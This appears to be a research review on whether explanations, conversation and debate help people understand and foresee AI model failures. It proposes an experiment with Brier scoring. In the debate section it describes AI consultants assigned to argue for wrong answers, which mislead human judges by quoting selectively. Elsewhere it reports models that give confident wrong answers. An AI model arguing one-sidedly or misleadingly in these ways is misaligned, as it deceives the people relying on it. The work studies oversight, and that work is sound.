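People with the Navigator did much better on the test than people without a chat, but they did not find the explanations significantly easier to understand. Compared with people without a chat, those who only heard about the limits rated the feature-importance chart as less detailed, which is a reasonable response to learning what it leaves out. The researchers did not ask how confident people were in their answers, so we can't tell from this experiment whether their confidence became better founded.

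### Did people simply learn to answer "cannot tell"?

The scores might have risen because the assistant made people reluctant to draw any conclusion. Someone who always answered "cannot tell" would get every answerable question wrong but still score 60%, almost the same as the people who heard only about the limits of the feature-importance chart.

The Navigator's users got more of the answerable questions right than people without a chat. Their scores on these questions rose by almost 13 points for feature-importance charts and by 13.4 points for what-if curves, and both increases were significant. So they had learned, at least to some extent, to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

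The evidence is weaker for people who heard only about the limits of the what-if curves. The reported totals imply that they scored about 4 points lower on answerable questions than without a chat. This could be due to chance or another error in the figures, or it could mean that some people became too cautious.

People may also have memorised which questions each explanation can answer. The instructions told those with an assistant to find out what the explanation could and couldn't show. They also suggested questions that closely resembled those on the test, such as whether a better payment record would raise the applicant's score. Memorising this would still be useful, because the loan officer's mistake was to treat an explanation of one decision as a rule for all applicants, and the test included questions about that mistake. But it might not help people notice a different kind of unsupported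 conclusion or interpret an unfamiliar chart.

The experiment also can't show that people needed a conversation, because no group used an ordinary chat assistant or read a written list of each explanation's limits. People without a chat also spent less time on the study, about 10 minutes rather than 16. A short paragraph under each chart might have taught people almost as much. But a list of every limit could be long, and the Navigator mentioned only the limits relevant to a person's question.

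### Why the two experiments had different results

The assistants built by He and colleagues mainly supplied whichever explanation a person requested. One compared the person's reasons with the model's, which shows where the two disagree but not which is right. In the other experiment, the Navigator looked for a particular misunderstanding and corrected it.

The experiments also measured different things. The study by He and colleagues measured whether people followed right and wrong advice, but not whether they could interpret the explanations correctly. Xuan and colleagues measured interpretation, but the Navigator's users never had to decide whether to accept the model's answer. Those users learned about the limits of an explanation, which are different from the limits of the model, so someone who knows that a curve can't rank features might still accept a wrong credit score.

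The results are therefore consistent, but they don't show that the Navigator would reduce overreliance. He and colleagues recommend that future assistants guide people through a model's weaknesses as well as its strengths. Such guidance would address overreliance more directly than stating a chart's limits, but they did not test it.

### Questioning one advocate or hearing two

A language model that defends its own answer gives people only one side of the argument, even if they can ask it anything. Researchers who study how people could supervise very capable AI systems have tested a similar situation, called consultancy, in which a person questions a model that must argue for an assigned answer, right or wrong. In the alternative, called debate, two models argue for opposite answers and the person decides between them.

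In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared conversation with debate, using statements about scientific developments that few people know well. For example, participants might have to decide whether the United States restricted an existing market for supersonic flights in the 1970s or was still exploring the technology. Each participant chose between two statements, then either questioned one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 or read a debate between two copies, and chose again.

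| | Questioned one model (80 people) | Read a debate (92 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 41 (51%) | 38 (41%) |
| Right afterwards | 39 (49%) | 53 (58%) |
| Changed from right to wrong | 18 | 4 |
| Changed from wrong to right | 16 | 19 |
| Average confidence before (0–100) | 57 | 58 |
| Average confidence afterwards | 73 | 68 |

People who questioned one model became much more confident but no more accurate. The conversation led many people to change their answers, but about as many switched from right to wrong as from wrong to right. People who read a debate became more accurate (*p* = 0.028), and their confidence rose less.

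The debate group had more room to improve because it started with fewer right answers, and the difference in final accuracy between the groups could be chance. If we allow for the different starting points by separating people who were right at first from those who were wrong, reading a debate mainly protected people from being talked out of a right answer. Of those who were right at first, 44% changed to the wrong answer after questioning one model, but only 11% did so after reading a debate. Of those who were wrong, 41% corrected themselves after questioning one model and 35% after reading a debate.

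Confidence was also more informative after a debate. Carro and colleagues combined several groups that had read debates and found that 61% of all answers were right, compared with 74% of answers given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100.

Earlier experiments also found mixed benefits from debate. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges were right 84% of the time when two humans debated and 74% when they questioned one human consultant. With AI systems in these roles, the figures were 78% and 80%, so debate had no advantage. The AI consultants of the time were bad at misleading judges, who were right more often when the consultant argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%).

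Later language models misled people more effectively. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found that human judges chose the wrong answer in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. A consultant arguing for the wrong answer often quoted passages that seemed to support it and avoided those that disproved it. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges were also right more often after a debate (about 70% of the time) than after a consultancy.

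Participants in all these experiments judged answers, and none had to predict what the model would do next. The experiments therefore show how one-sided conversation can mislead people about a subject, but they don't test whether a debate about a model's behaviour would help people understand the model.

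## How well can people foresee a model's failures?

The people who questioned Claude Opus 4.5 or read its debates could study its arguments before judging an answer, but people who delegate work to a model have to decide beforehand which tasks to trust it with. The loan officer could leave simple applications to the model and decide the complicated ones personally, but this works only if the model makes most of its mistakes on the complicated ones.

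Foreseeing a failure is a different skill from spotting one. In the maze experiments, people who saw a path cross a wall still couldn't tell which maze the AI would get wrong next. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) and *Human Learning about AI Performance* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) tested foresight by asking people, before they saw a model's answer to a question, how likely it was to be correct. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested spotting by asking people how likely an answer in front of them was to be right. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies. One comes close to testing foresight, but people judged how hard questions would be for other people, not for a model.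 The other tested how well people checked models' answers.

### Generalising from one answer to another

Nobody can try a model on every question, so people draw conclusions from the answers they have seen. Vafa and colleagues call the rule they follow the human generalization function. It takes a question *x′* and the model's answer to it, and gives a person's belief that the model will answer another question *x* correctly. The effect of seeing the answer is the change in that belief:

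belief change = *b*(*x* | *x′*) − *b*(*x*)

Here *b*(*x*) is the probability the person gave before seeing the answer to *x′*, and *b*(*x* | *x′*) is the probability afterwards.

To measure this, the researchers asked people how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

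In a pilot, for most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model answer one did not change people's beliefs about how it would do on the other. For example, people learn little about a model's arithmetic from seeing it answer a question about a television sitcom. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would change beliefs, and used more of these in the survey.

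BERT predicted people's reactions fairly well. Given one pair that changed beliefs and one that did not, it ranked them correctly about 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 60% for a simple rule based only on whether the first answer was right. People therefore generalise in regular ways. According to BERT's predictions, they are also more likely to change their minds after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%).

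### Why a more capable model can do worse

These generalisations can make a more capable model the worse choice. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that both do arithmetic perfectly. Model A can do nothing else. Model B can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind.

| | Arithmetic | Single-variable calculus | Multivariable calculus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
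| Model B | Right | Wrong | Right |

A person who tries model A soon learns to use it only for arithmetic, where it never fails. A person who sees model B do advanced calculus will probably trust it with all three subjects. Suppose each person has one question in each subject, a right answer scores 1 point, and a mistake loses *c* points. Model A then scores 1 point and model B scores 2 − *c*. Model B does worse if *c* is greater than 1, even though it can answer everything that model A can.

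To see whether real models have this problem, Vafa and colleagues scored eight of them. A model's score on each question was *b*, the person's belief that it would answer correctly, if its answer was right, and *α*(1 − *b*) if its answer was wrong, where *α* is the weight on mistakes. A person should use the model only when their certainty is at least *α* ÷ (1 + *α*), so someone who considers a mistake 99 times as important as a right answer should be at least 99% sure. The researchers then scaled the scores to lie between 0 and 1.

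| Certainty required | Alpaca (7B) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models at 50% and worst at 99%, where Alpaca, a much weaker model, came first. But the differences at 99% are tiny. The score there depends almost entirely on how much people believed in the model on questions it got wrong. That belief works out to an average of a little over 60% for both GPT-4 and Alpaca, and is only one or two points higher for GPT-4. With 500 sampled pairs of questions, a difference that small could be chance.

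The test also used BERT's estimates of people's beliefs, not beliefs reported by people who had seen these models' answers. Someone who requires 99% certainty would not use a model they thought had a 60% chance of being right, so the score doesn't directly measure failures on tasks that people would give to a model. The calculus example shows that a more capable model can do worse when people use it, but the data are weak evidence that GPT-4 did. All eight models are long out of date.

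### Expecting a model to struggle where people do

Dreyfuss and Raux tested a way of generalising they call performance anthropomorphism, in which people assume that tasks hard for them are also hard for a model. They gave 414 mathematics questions from an international school test to ChatGPT and to people. ChatGPT got 82% right and people got 67%. A question's difficulty for people did not correlate with whether ChatGPT answered it correctly.

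Another 911 people then predicted ChatGPT's success on some of the questions, and 222 predicted the success of a randomly chosen person. On average, people expected ChatGPT to get 80% right, which was almost exactly correct. But they overestimated it on easy questions and underestimated it on hard ones, and they could barely predict which questions it would get wrong. Their predictions explained only 0.2% of the variation in ChatGPT's results, while predictions about people explained 39% of the variation in people's results.

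They also learned from ChatGPT's answers as they would from a student's. After it failed a question, they lowered their expectations more if the question was easy. This makes sense for a student, because one who can't do easy problems will probably fail the hard ones too, but it misled them about ChatGPT.

Human difficulty was useless for predicting ChatGPT's errors on these questions, but the result doesn't show that people overlooked a better clue, and the questions may not have contained one. Dreyfuss and Raux take no position on whether starting from human difficulty was a mistake, since language models learn from human writing.

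*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports experiments in which people expected an AI that was good at one thing to be good at others, even after they had seen evidence against this. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people predicted the choices GPT-4o would make on a user's behalf, and their average predictions were closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. This suggests that people use themselves as a model of the AI when they predict its choices and its failures, although the experiment tested only choices.

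### Errors on easy questions

How hard people expect a question to be is sometimes a useful guide to whether a model will get it wrong. Zhou and colleagues tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023 on additions, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical tasks such as rearranging a schedule. They rated all the questions on a common difficulty scale, based on how likely people thought the average person was to fail. The models generally made more errors on questions rated as harder.

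This seems to contradict Dreyfuss and Raux, perhaps because the questions were very different. The additions alone involved numbers of one to 100 digits, whereas a school test covers a much narrower range. People may foresee that a model will do worse on very large sums than on small ones, yet still be unable to tell which of two ordinary problems it will get wrong.

Even so, Zhou and colleagues found almost no level of difficulty at which people could safely stop checking the models' answers. The one exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. None of the LLaMA models reached 60% accuracy on the easiest questions. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear gain on easy ones.

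The wording of a question could also affect whether a model answers it correctly. Zhou and colleagues describe a user who has seen a model add very long numbers and is baffled when it fails at "Add 3913 and 92". The user then types "3913 + 92 =" and gets the right answer. Newer models were less sensitive to wording, but not at every level of difficulty.

People did not make up for these errors by checking the answers. In the second study, they often accepted wrong answers, including on questions they could recognise as hard. The exceptions were easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, where answers are simple to verify and people rarely accepted wrong ones.

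### What later models changed

Zhou and colleagues left out models that reason at length before answering. They later collected examples of similar failures by o1-preview (an early reasoning model) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but these are anecdotes without error rates. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, tested the leading reasoning models of mid-2025 on tasks such as counting and simple logic. The models still failed consistently, and simplifying a well-known puzzle did not always help them. Those models are now more than a year old, so their failures may not be typical of current models.

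More recent measurements suggest that people and reasoning models often fail on the same questions. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compared them on 160 problems about finding the most plausible explanation. People were right 85% of the time on problems that at least three-quarters of the models got right, but only 49% of the time on problems that at least three-quarters got wrong. The correlation between people's accuracy and the models' was 0.67. Someone who expected the models to fail on problems that people find hard would have predicted their performance much better here than on Dreyfuss and Raux's mathematics questions.

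Whether models struggle with the same problems as people depends on the model and the task. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) compared the two on computer code deliberately made hard to read. The accuracy of small reasoning models correlated with people's at 0.30 to 0.47, but the correlation was near zero for models trained mainly to write code or follow instructions. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) suggests the opposite trend for stronger models. As models get better at reasoning, they solve more of the problems that people find hard, so human difficulty becomes a poorer guide to which problems the models still fail.

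None of these three papers tested how well people predict a model's failures. They show that a task's difficulty for humans would be anywhere from a useless clue to a fairly good one. A person can't know how useful it is for a given model and task without a record of the model's results.

### Learning from examples

A person could acquire such a record by watching the model work. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written descriptions. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either all on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complex. Before seeing each result, people guessed whether the tool would succeed and earned 10 cents if they were right. Afterwards, they bid money for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams and earn 50 cents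 for each success.

| Failures seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Bid that matches the observed success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

The last column is calculated for a hypothetical bidder who cared only about average winnings and expected the tool to keep failing at the same rate. People's bids moved in the right direction but fell by only 6 cents, compared with 20 cents for this bidder. But people had good reason to be cautious, because success now also depended on how well they wrote the description.

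The researchers had expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off the tool more, as the results of Dreyfuss and Raux would suggest. But bids averaged 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after failures on complex ones, and the difference was not significant. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind a tool with unusual weaknesses if those weaknesses are clear to them. Everyone knows what a calculator can do, for instance, even though it is nothing like a person. The average bids measure how much people wanted to use the tool overall, not whether they had learned which diagrams it would fail on.

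### Teaching people written error patterns

Written descriptions of a model's failures could save people the work of finding the patterns themselves. In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues used a program to group the questions a model tended to get wrong and describe each group in words, then taught people the descriptions. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) reports that this training made people more accurate when an image-recognition model helped them classify pictures, but not when GPT-3.5 helped them answer exam questions.

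Stringham and colleagues investigated why. They first asked whether the errors formed patterns worth teaching, and used two measures:

coverage = (errors that fit the pattern) ÷ (all the model's errors)

error ratio = (errors that fit the pattern) ÷ (right answers that fit the pattern)

Suppose a model makes 100 errors, 20 of them on a set of 60 questions about percentages. The pattern "questions about percentages" has a coverage of 20% (20 of the 100 errors) and an error ratio of 0.5 (20 wrong answers to 40 right ones). Stringham and colleagues considered a pattern worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning the model gets at least one in three of the questions that fit the pattern wrong.

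On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 had five such patterns, which covered 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o, a better model, had only one, which covered 11.2%. Someone who learned that pattern perfectly but knew nothing else about GPT-4o would fail to foresee almost nine-tenths of its errors. The researchers grouped problems only by the school skill they required, so other patterns may exist. But if better models make fewer and more scattered errors, there will be fewer patterns to teach people.

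Stringham and colleagues also objected to how Mozannar and colleagues had measured success. A person who knows that the model will fail may still give a wrong answer, because the problem is too hard for that person as well. Stringham and colleagues therefore repeated the exam experiment with 20 people, but asked them only whether they would use the AI for each question. After learning the patterns, 18 of the 20 were better at anticipating when the model would fail, and the average improvement was large (0.88 standard deviations). People without a graduate-level background in computer science gained 20 percentage points, and those with one gained 11.

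| Subject of the question | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| General facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Matched none of the taught patterns | 0% | 63% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

The training made people much worse on some subjects. Stringham and colleagues think people applied descriptions to questions they did not fit. The rise on questions that matched none of the patterns is more puzzling. It suggests that part of the gain came from something else, such as a general change in how willing people were to use the AI.

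The experiment had no control group, and people answered the same 20 questions both times, so practice or seeing the questions again could also have helped. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, because the researchers could not get reliable answers from crowd workers. The experiment shows that teaching error patterns is promising, but a proper test would use new questions and a control group that studied something else.

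### Finding the cause of a failure

Explanations can help people work out why a system failed. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, showed 70 people videos of a software agent trying to make coffee in a simple computer game with strange recipes, some using lava. In each of four videos, the researchers had changed something in the game, for example by moving or blocking an object the agent needed. People had to choose the object and what had happened to it from lists that allowed 16 combinations.

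Everyone saw the video and four still pictures from it. A randomly chosen group of 37 also saw, beside each still, a generated picture of what the agent would have needed to see to act correctly. This group identified the cause 64.9% of the time, compared with 26.5% for the 33 people in the control group. Guessing would give about 6%. The advantage appeared in all four videos. But even with the extra pictures, only 27% of people noticed when the missing object was one the recipe didn't need.

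This is a large gain with a proper control, but participants were diagnosing failures they had already seen, not predicting which changes would make the agent fail. Someone who learns that the agent failed because a stove had moved might well expect trouble from a moved microwave, but the experiment did not test this. The researchers had also deliberately made the agent brittle by never changing its surroundings during training, so its failures had a single clear cause, while a language model's failures often don't. People who saw the extra pictures also trusted the agent more, though every video showed it failing.

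### The model's confidence and the reader's

A model may contain information about its likely errors that its users never see. When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each option, and a low probability for the chosen option suggests that the answer may be wrong. Steyvers and colleagues compared these probabilities with the judgements of 301 people, who read answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

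People and models were scored on how often they gave a randomly chosen right answer more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. People who saw the models' ordinary explanations scored 59% to 60%, while the models' own probabilities scored 75% to 78%. The explanations therefore conveyed little of the probabilities' information about which answers were right.

People also overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions, though the choice of questions probably exaggerated this. The researchers picked questions from across the models' range of confidence, so GPT-3.5 was right on only 55% of them and PaLM 2 on 50%. Anyone who expected the models to do as well as usual would have overestimated their accuracy. The choice of questions doesn't explain why people were so bad at telling right answers from wrong ones.

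In a second experiment, the researchers varied how long the explanations were and how sure they sounded. GPT-3.5's long explanations typically had 115 words and its short ones 34, while the briefest replies gave only an answer and a level of certainty. People were more confident after longer explanations but no better at judging them. They scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with the briefest replies, a difference that could be due to chance.

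Phrases such as "I am not sure" made people less confident in the model's answers. The researchers then looked only at cases in which the wording happened to match the model's probability, so that people read an unsure explanation when the probability was low. In these cases, people's confidence was closer to the models' actual accuracy, and they distinguished right from wrong answers better. The researchers selected these cases from existing data and did not test a model that adjusts its wording as it talks. People's own answers to the questions did not improve, since they rarely knew enough to correct the model. Mozannar and colleagues may have found no benefit on exam questions for the same reason.

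### Can a model say where it will fail?

People who want to plan around a model's failures need a warning before it answers. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* shows that some of the necessary information exists by then. The researchers trained simple programs to read a model's internal activity after it had received a question but before it had written anything, and these programs could predict whether it would succeed. This doesn't show that the model itself could report the same thing if a user asked.

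The predictions also got worse when models reasoned at length, which was when reasoning helped them most. The length of the reasoning increasingly reflected how hard a problem was for people rather than how likely the model was to fail. So a user who takes long reasoning as a sign that the model is likely to fail may be making the same mistake as Dreyfuss and Raux's participants.

A model's expressed confidence is an imperfect guide to where it will fail. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested current commercial models in a preregistered study and found that their confidence was higher than their accuracy on average, as people's often is. They were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones, so their confidence varied less with difficulty than their accuracy did, and it gave too little warning where failure was most likely.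 Confidence could still help people judge which of two tasks is riskier, and someone with a record of a model's past results could correct for the bias.

A model can also warn people by declining to answer. Zhou and colleagues measured how often models guessed when they did not give a right answer:

guessing rate = (wrong answers) ÷ (wrong answers + questions the model avoided)

If a model fails on ten questions, answering nine wrongly and declining one, its guessing rate is 90%. Among models from 2020 to 2023, this rate rose as developers made them larger and trained them to follow instructions. Early models often produced text that was plainly not an answer, while later ones gave plausible wrong answers, and GPT-4 hardly ever avoided a question. Models generally did not decline more often as questions got harder, so people could not use refusals to predict where a model would fail.

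Zhou and colleagues suggest that training may have caused this, because developers had often penalised answers that sounded uncertain. If so, different training could make models decline to answer more often when they are likely to be wrong. But a model that declined too readily would be less useful, and people would learn nothing about its limits if it declined at random.

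## How can one test whether talking with a model helps people predict its failures?

None of the experiments described so far asked people to predict a language model's failures both before and after talking with it. The experiment proposed below would do so. Nobody has run it, but most of its parts come from published experiments.

*Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) comes closest to testing this. In the study, 246 people read a chatbot's instructions and rated it on six traits, such as empathy and toxicity, then talked with it for ten minutes and rated it again. The researchers compared both ratings with scores calculated from the model's internal activity. People's ratings were further from these scores after the conversation. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average error rose from 0.57 to 0.63 for an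 ordinary assistant and from 0.63 to 0.71 for a role-playing character.

Everyone then had a second conversation. Some people again had only the chat, and by the end of the study they rated their ability to predict the model 0.41 points higher on a seven-point scale than at the start, a barely significant rise (*p* = 0.046). Others saw a display of the internal scores, and they rated the chatbot more accurately and did not become more confident.

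One participant found the chatbot "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest possible rating for empathy, although the chatbot's internal empathy score was negative on every turn. This looks like an illusion of understanding, but the replies did read as supportive, so it is unclear whether the participant or the score was wrong. A less debatable test would ask people to predict which tasks the model will get wrong, using tasks with answers that anyone can check.

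### Five groups

The researchers would randomly assign participants to five groups. Everyone would study the same 20 answers from a language model, each marked right or wrong, and four of the groups would also get an explanation.

| Group | What people get besides the sample answers |
|---|---|
| Samples only | Nothing |
| Written explanation | The model's own written account of where it succeeds and fails |
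| Transcript | Another participant's conversation with the model, to read |
| Conversation | A conversation with the model |
| Outside explainer | A conversation with a different model, which explains the first |

Comparing the written explanation with the samples alone shows what an explanation's content adds to a record of the model's results. The model should write this explanation under the same instructions it follows in conversation, and at about the length of an average conversation. Otherwise, a shorter text or a worse author could be the only reason readers learn less than people who talk with the model.

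The transcript group makes it possible to separate the effect of a conversation's content from the effect of taking part in it. If transcript readers forecast better than people with the written explanation, the questions probably drew out useful information that the explanation lacked. If people who talk with the model forecast better than transcript readers, who see the same words, the interaction itself helps.

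Psychologists call this a yoked control, and earlier results suggest that the comparison could go either way. Markant and Gureckis (2014), in *Is it better to select or to receive?*, compared people who chose their own examples while learning to sort things into categories with people who saw the same examples without choosing them. They argue that choosing can help because learners pick examples that test their current guess, which other learners may not share. Their results depended on both whether people chose their examples and the structure of the problem.

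Research on teaching has found better results for observers. In *Observing tutorial dialogues collaboratively* (2008), pairs of students who watched a video of someone else's physics tutorial learned to solve problems as well as students who had a tutor. Chi, Kang and Yaghmourian found in *Why Students Learn More From Dialogue* that students also learned more from videos of tutorials than from videos of lectures. But these students watched in pairs and could discuss what they saw. *Audience Design through Social Interaction during Group Discussion* cites evidence that people understand a conversation better when they take part in it than when they overhear it. If transcripts worked as well as talking, a developer could publish a few good conversations about a model's weaknesses, and readers wouldn't have to think of the right questions themselves.

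Each transcript reader should resemble the person whose conversation they read. *An In Vivo Study of Self-Regulated Study Sequencing in Introductory Psychology Courses* matched students by their scores on an earlier test. Here, the researchers could match people by their first set of forecasts. Participants would arrive in waves so that each reader could get a finished conversation from the previous wave.

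Comparing the model with an outside explainer, another model of similar ability, tests whether self-knowledge matters. If people learn more from the model itself, its explanations probably include information about itself that an outsider can't provide. Both explainers need the 20 marked answers, because a language model in a new conversation has no access to its answers from earlier ones. People may also want to type in a task and watch the model attempt it. With the outside explainer, the software would pass such requests to the first model and show its answer. Otherwise, people who talked with the model itself would see more of its behaviour, and the researchers could mistake the benefit of watching it for that of its self-knowledge.

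### The procedure

1. Participants forecast how likely the model is to fail on each of 40 tasks. They also rate how well they understand where it fails.
2. They spend 15 minutes with their group's materials.
3. They rate their understanding again, then forecast failures on 40 new tasks without the materials or a chatbot.
4. Half of each group writes out how the model works and where it fails, while the other half copies an unrelated text. Everyone then rates their understanding once more.
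5. A month later, participants rate their understanding and forecast failures on another 40 tasks.

People make the second set of forecasts before writing an explanation because writing may make them more cautious. If they wrote first, the researchers couldn't tell whether the conversation or the writing had changed their predictions. The copying task shows how much ratings fall simply because people give them again.

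The tasks should be ones that participants understand, such as planning a rota or reading a chart, because people with no intuition about a task can learn little from an explanation about where a model errs. Mindlin and colleagues tested people on the same cases before and after the learning phase. New tasks are a harder test because remembering earlier cases doesn't help. Half of the new tasks should resemble those in the sample answers, and half should be of unfamiliar kinds.

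A language model may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so the researchers would run each task 20 times beforehand to estimate how often the model fails it. They would also have to keep the setting the same, because *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) describes tasks that models solved when given nothing else but failed during a dialogue. Participants should therefore know that they are predicting failures in a fresh conversation with a fixed prompt.

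Participants may also consult a chatbot of their own during the study. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026), an online experiment, excluded 26 of 1,045 participants because they admitted using AI to complete it, and others may have done so without admitting it. Running part of the study in a supervised room would show whether outside chatbot use affects the results.

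Every group gets 15 minutes because reading is otherwise much quicker than talking, as *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025) found when it compared short persuasive texts with discussions. Some readers will still finish early, but they can use the remaining time to review the sample answers.

The one-month delay follows *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), which recontacted people a month after an AI had tried to change their political opinions and found that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained. Knowledge about a model may fade at a different rate from an opinion. If people forget what they learned but still feel that they understand the model, they could have an illusion of understanding after a month that they did not have on the day of the conversation.

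### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score, which meteorologists use to grade weather forecasts, is the average squared distance between a forecast and what happened:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the model fails and 0 if it succeeds, and lower scores are better. Suppose that a model fails on 30 of 100 tasks. Person A predicts a 30% chance of failure for every task. Person B found the conversation reassuring and predicts 10% for every task. Person C learned something about where the model goes wrong and predicts 45% for the tasks it fails and 25% for the rest.

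For A, each failure contributes (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 and each success contributes (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09, so the score is (30 × 0.49 + 70 × 0.09) ÷ 100 = 0.21. The same calculation gives the other scores.

| Person | Forecast on the 30 failures | Forecast on the 70 successes | Brier score | Accuracy with a 50% cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 30% | 0.21 | 70% |
| B | 10% | 10% | 0.25 | 70% |
| C | 45% | 25% | 0.13 | 70% |

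In the last column, any forecast above 50% counts as a prediction of failure. No forecast is that high, so all three people count as predicting success on every task, and each is right 70 times. A study that reported only accuracy would miss both C's learning and B's false reassurance.

When a task's outcome varies from run to run, the average score over many runs is:

average score = (forecast − failure rate)² + failure rate × (1 − failure rate)

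People can reduce only the first part, and they minimize it by stating the true failure rate. Nobody gains by exaggerating or hedging, so the Brier score is a good basis for paying participants. The second part is unavoidable. If a model fails a task in 6 of 20 runs, even someone who predicts a 30% failure rate scores 0.21, so researchers should report the best possible score alongside people's actual scores.

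The model's overall failure rate also affects the test. In the bicycle experiment, the model did badly on half of the practice cases, and *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* warns that this may have distorted people's sense of its reliability. The researchers plan to use a more realistic rate in their full study. But a very low rate makes forecasts hard to tell apart. If a model failed on 5% of tasks, someone who thought it never failed would score 0.050, and someone who knew only the overall rate would score 0.0475. A rate of about 30%, in both the samples and the tests, is a compromise. Reaching that rate might require a weaker model or unusually hard tasks, and people might learn less about a model that rarely fails.

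### Calibration and discrimination

Forecasts can differ in calibration and in discrimination. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) distinguishes the two for a model's confidence in its own answers. Calibration there means correctly estimating the average error rate, while discrimination means identifying which particular answers are wrong.

Person A is perfectly calibrated, because the model fails on 30% of the tasks to which A gives a 30% chance of failure. But A can't discriminate at all. With forecasts like A's, the loan officer would know how many of the model's decisions to expect to be wrong, but not which ones to check. B can't discriminate either, and is also badly calibrated, because the model fails three times as often as B expects.

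C discriminates perfectly, because C gives every failure a higher forecast than every success. But C is poorly calibrated. The model always fails when C says 45% and never fails when C says 25%, so those forecasts should have been much closer to 100% and 0%.

The Brier score combines both qualities. It equals the score for always stating the overall failure rate, here 0.21, plus a penalty for poor calibration and minus a credit for discrimination.

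| Person | Calibration penalty | Discrimination credit | Brier score | Failure ranked above success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 50% |
| B | 0.04 | 0 | 0.25 | 50% |
| C | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 100% |

The last column shows how often a randomly chosen failure gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen success, counting ties as half. Real participants are unlikely to come near C's 100%. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* reports that models' own confidence scores about 70% to 85% on the same measure when used to separate right from wrong answers to realistic factual questions. In one of the paper's examples, because this separation is imperfect, a model that cut its error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers would have to discard more than half of its right ones.

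### How many people and how many tasks

The number of people depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. Suppose that this is a Brier difference of 0.02, about what separates A from someone who says 16% for every task. Suppose also that people's scores within a group have a standard deviation of 0.06, which a pilot study would have to check. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, each group needs:

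2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.06 ÷ 0.02)² ≈ 142 people

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Five groups would need 710 people. Adjusting for each person's first set of forecasts would reduce the noise in the comparison, much as Karny and colleagues did with people's first session. If first and second scores had a correlation of 0.5, about 106 people per group would be enough.

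This calculation covers one main comparison. That should be conversation against written explanation, because developers and employers have to choose between the two. If all four comparisons counted equally, the researchers would need a stricter threshold to avoid chance findings. Dividing the 5% threshold by four raises the requirement to about 201 people per group.

The comparison with the outside explainer will probably remain uncertain, because the proposed experiment could reveal a large advantage from self-knowledge but could not rule out a small one. When Mayne and colleagues used language models as predictors, explanations from other models helped 88% to 95% as much as a model's own. If the same held for people and a conversation raised their scores by 0.02, self-knowledge would account for only about 0.002 of that gain. Detecting that difference would take about 14,000 people per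 group.

Adding participants doesn't correct for unrepresentative tasks. For example, a model might tell many participants that it makes mistakes with percentages. If a quarter of the test tasks happened to involve percentages, conversation would look very useful however many people took part.

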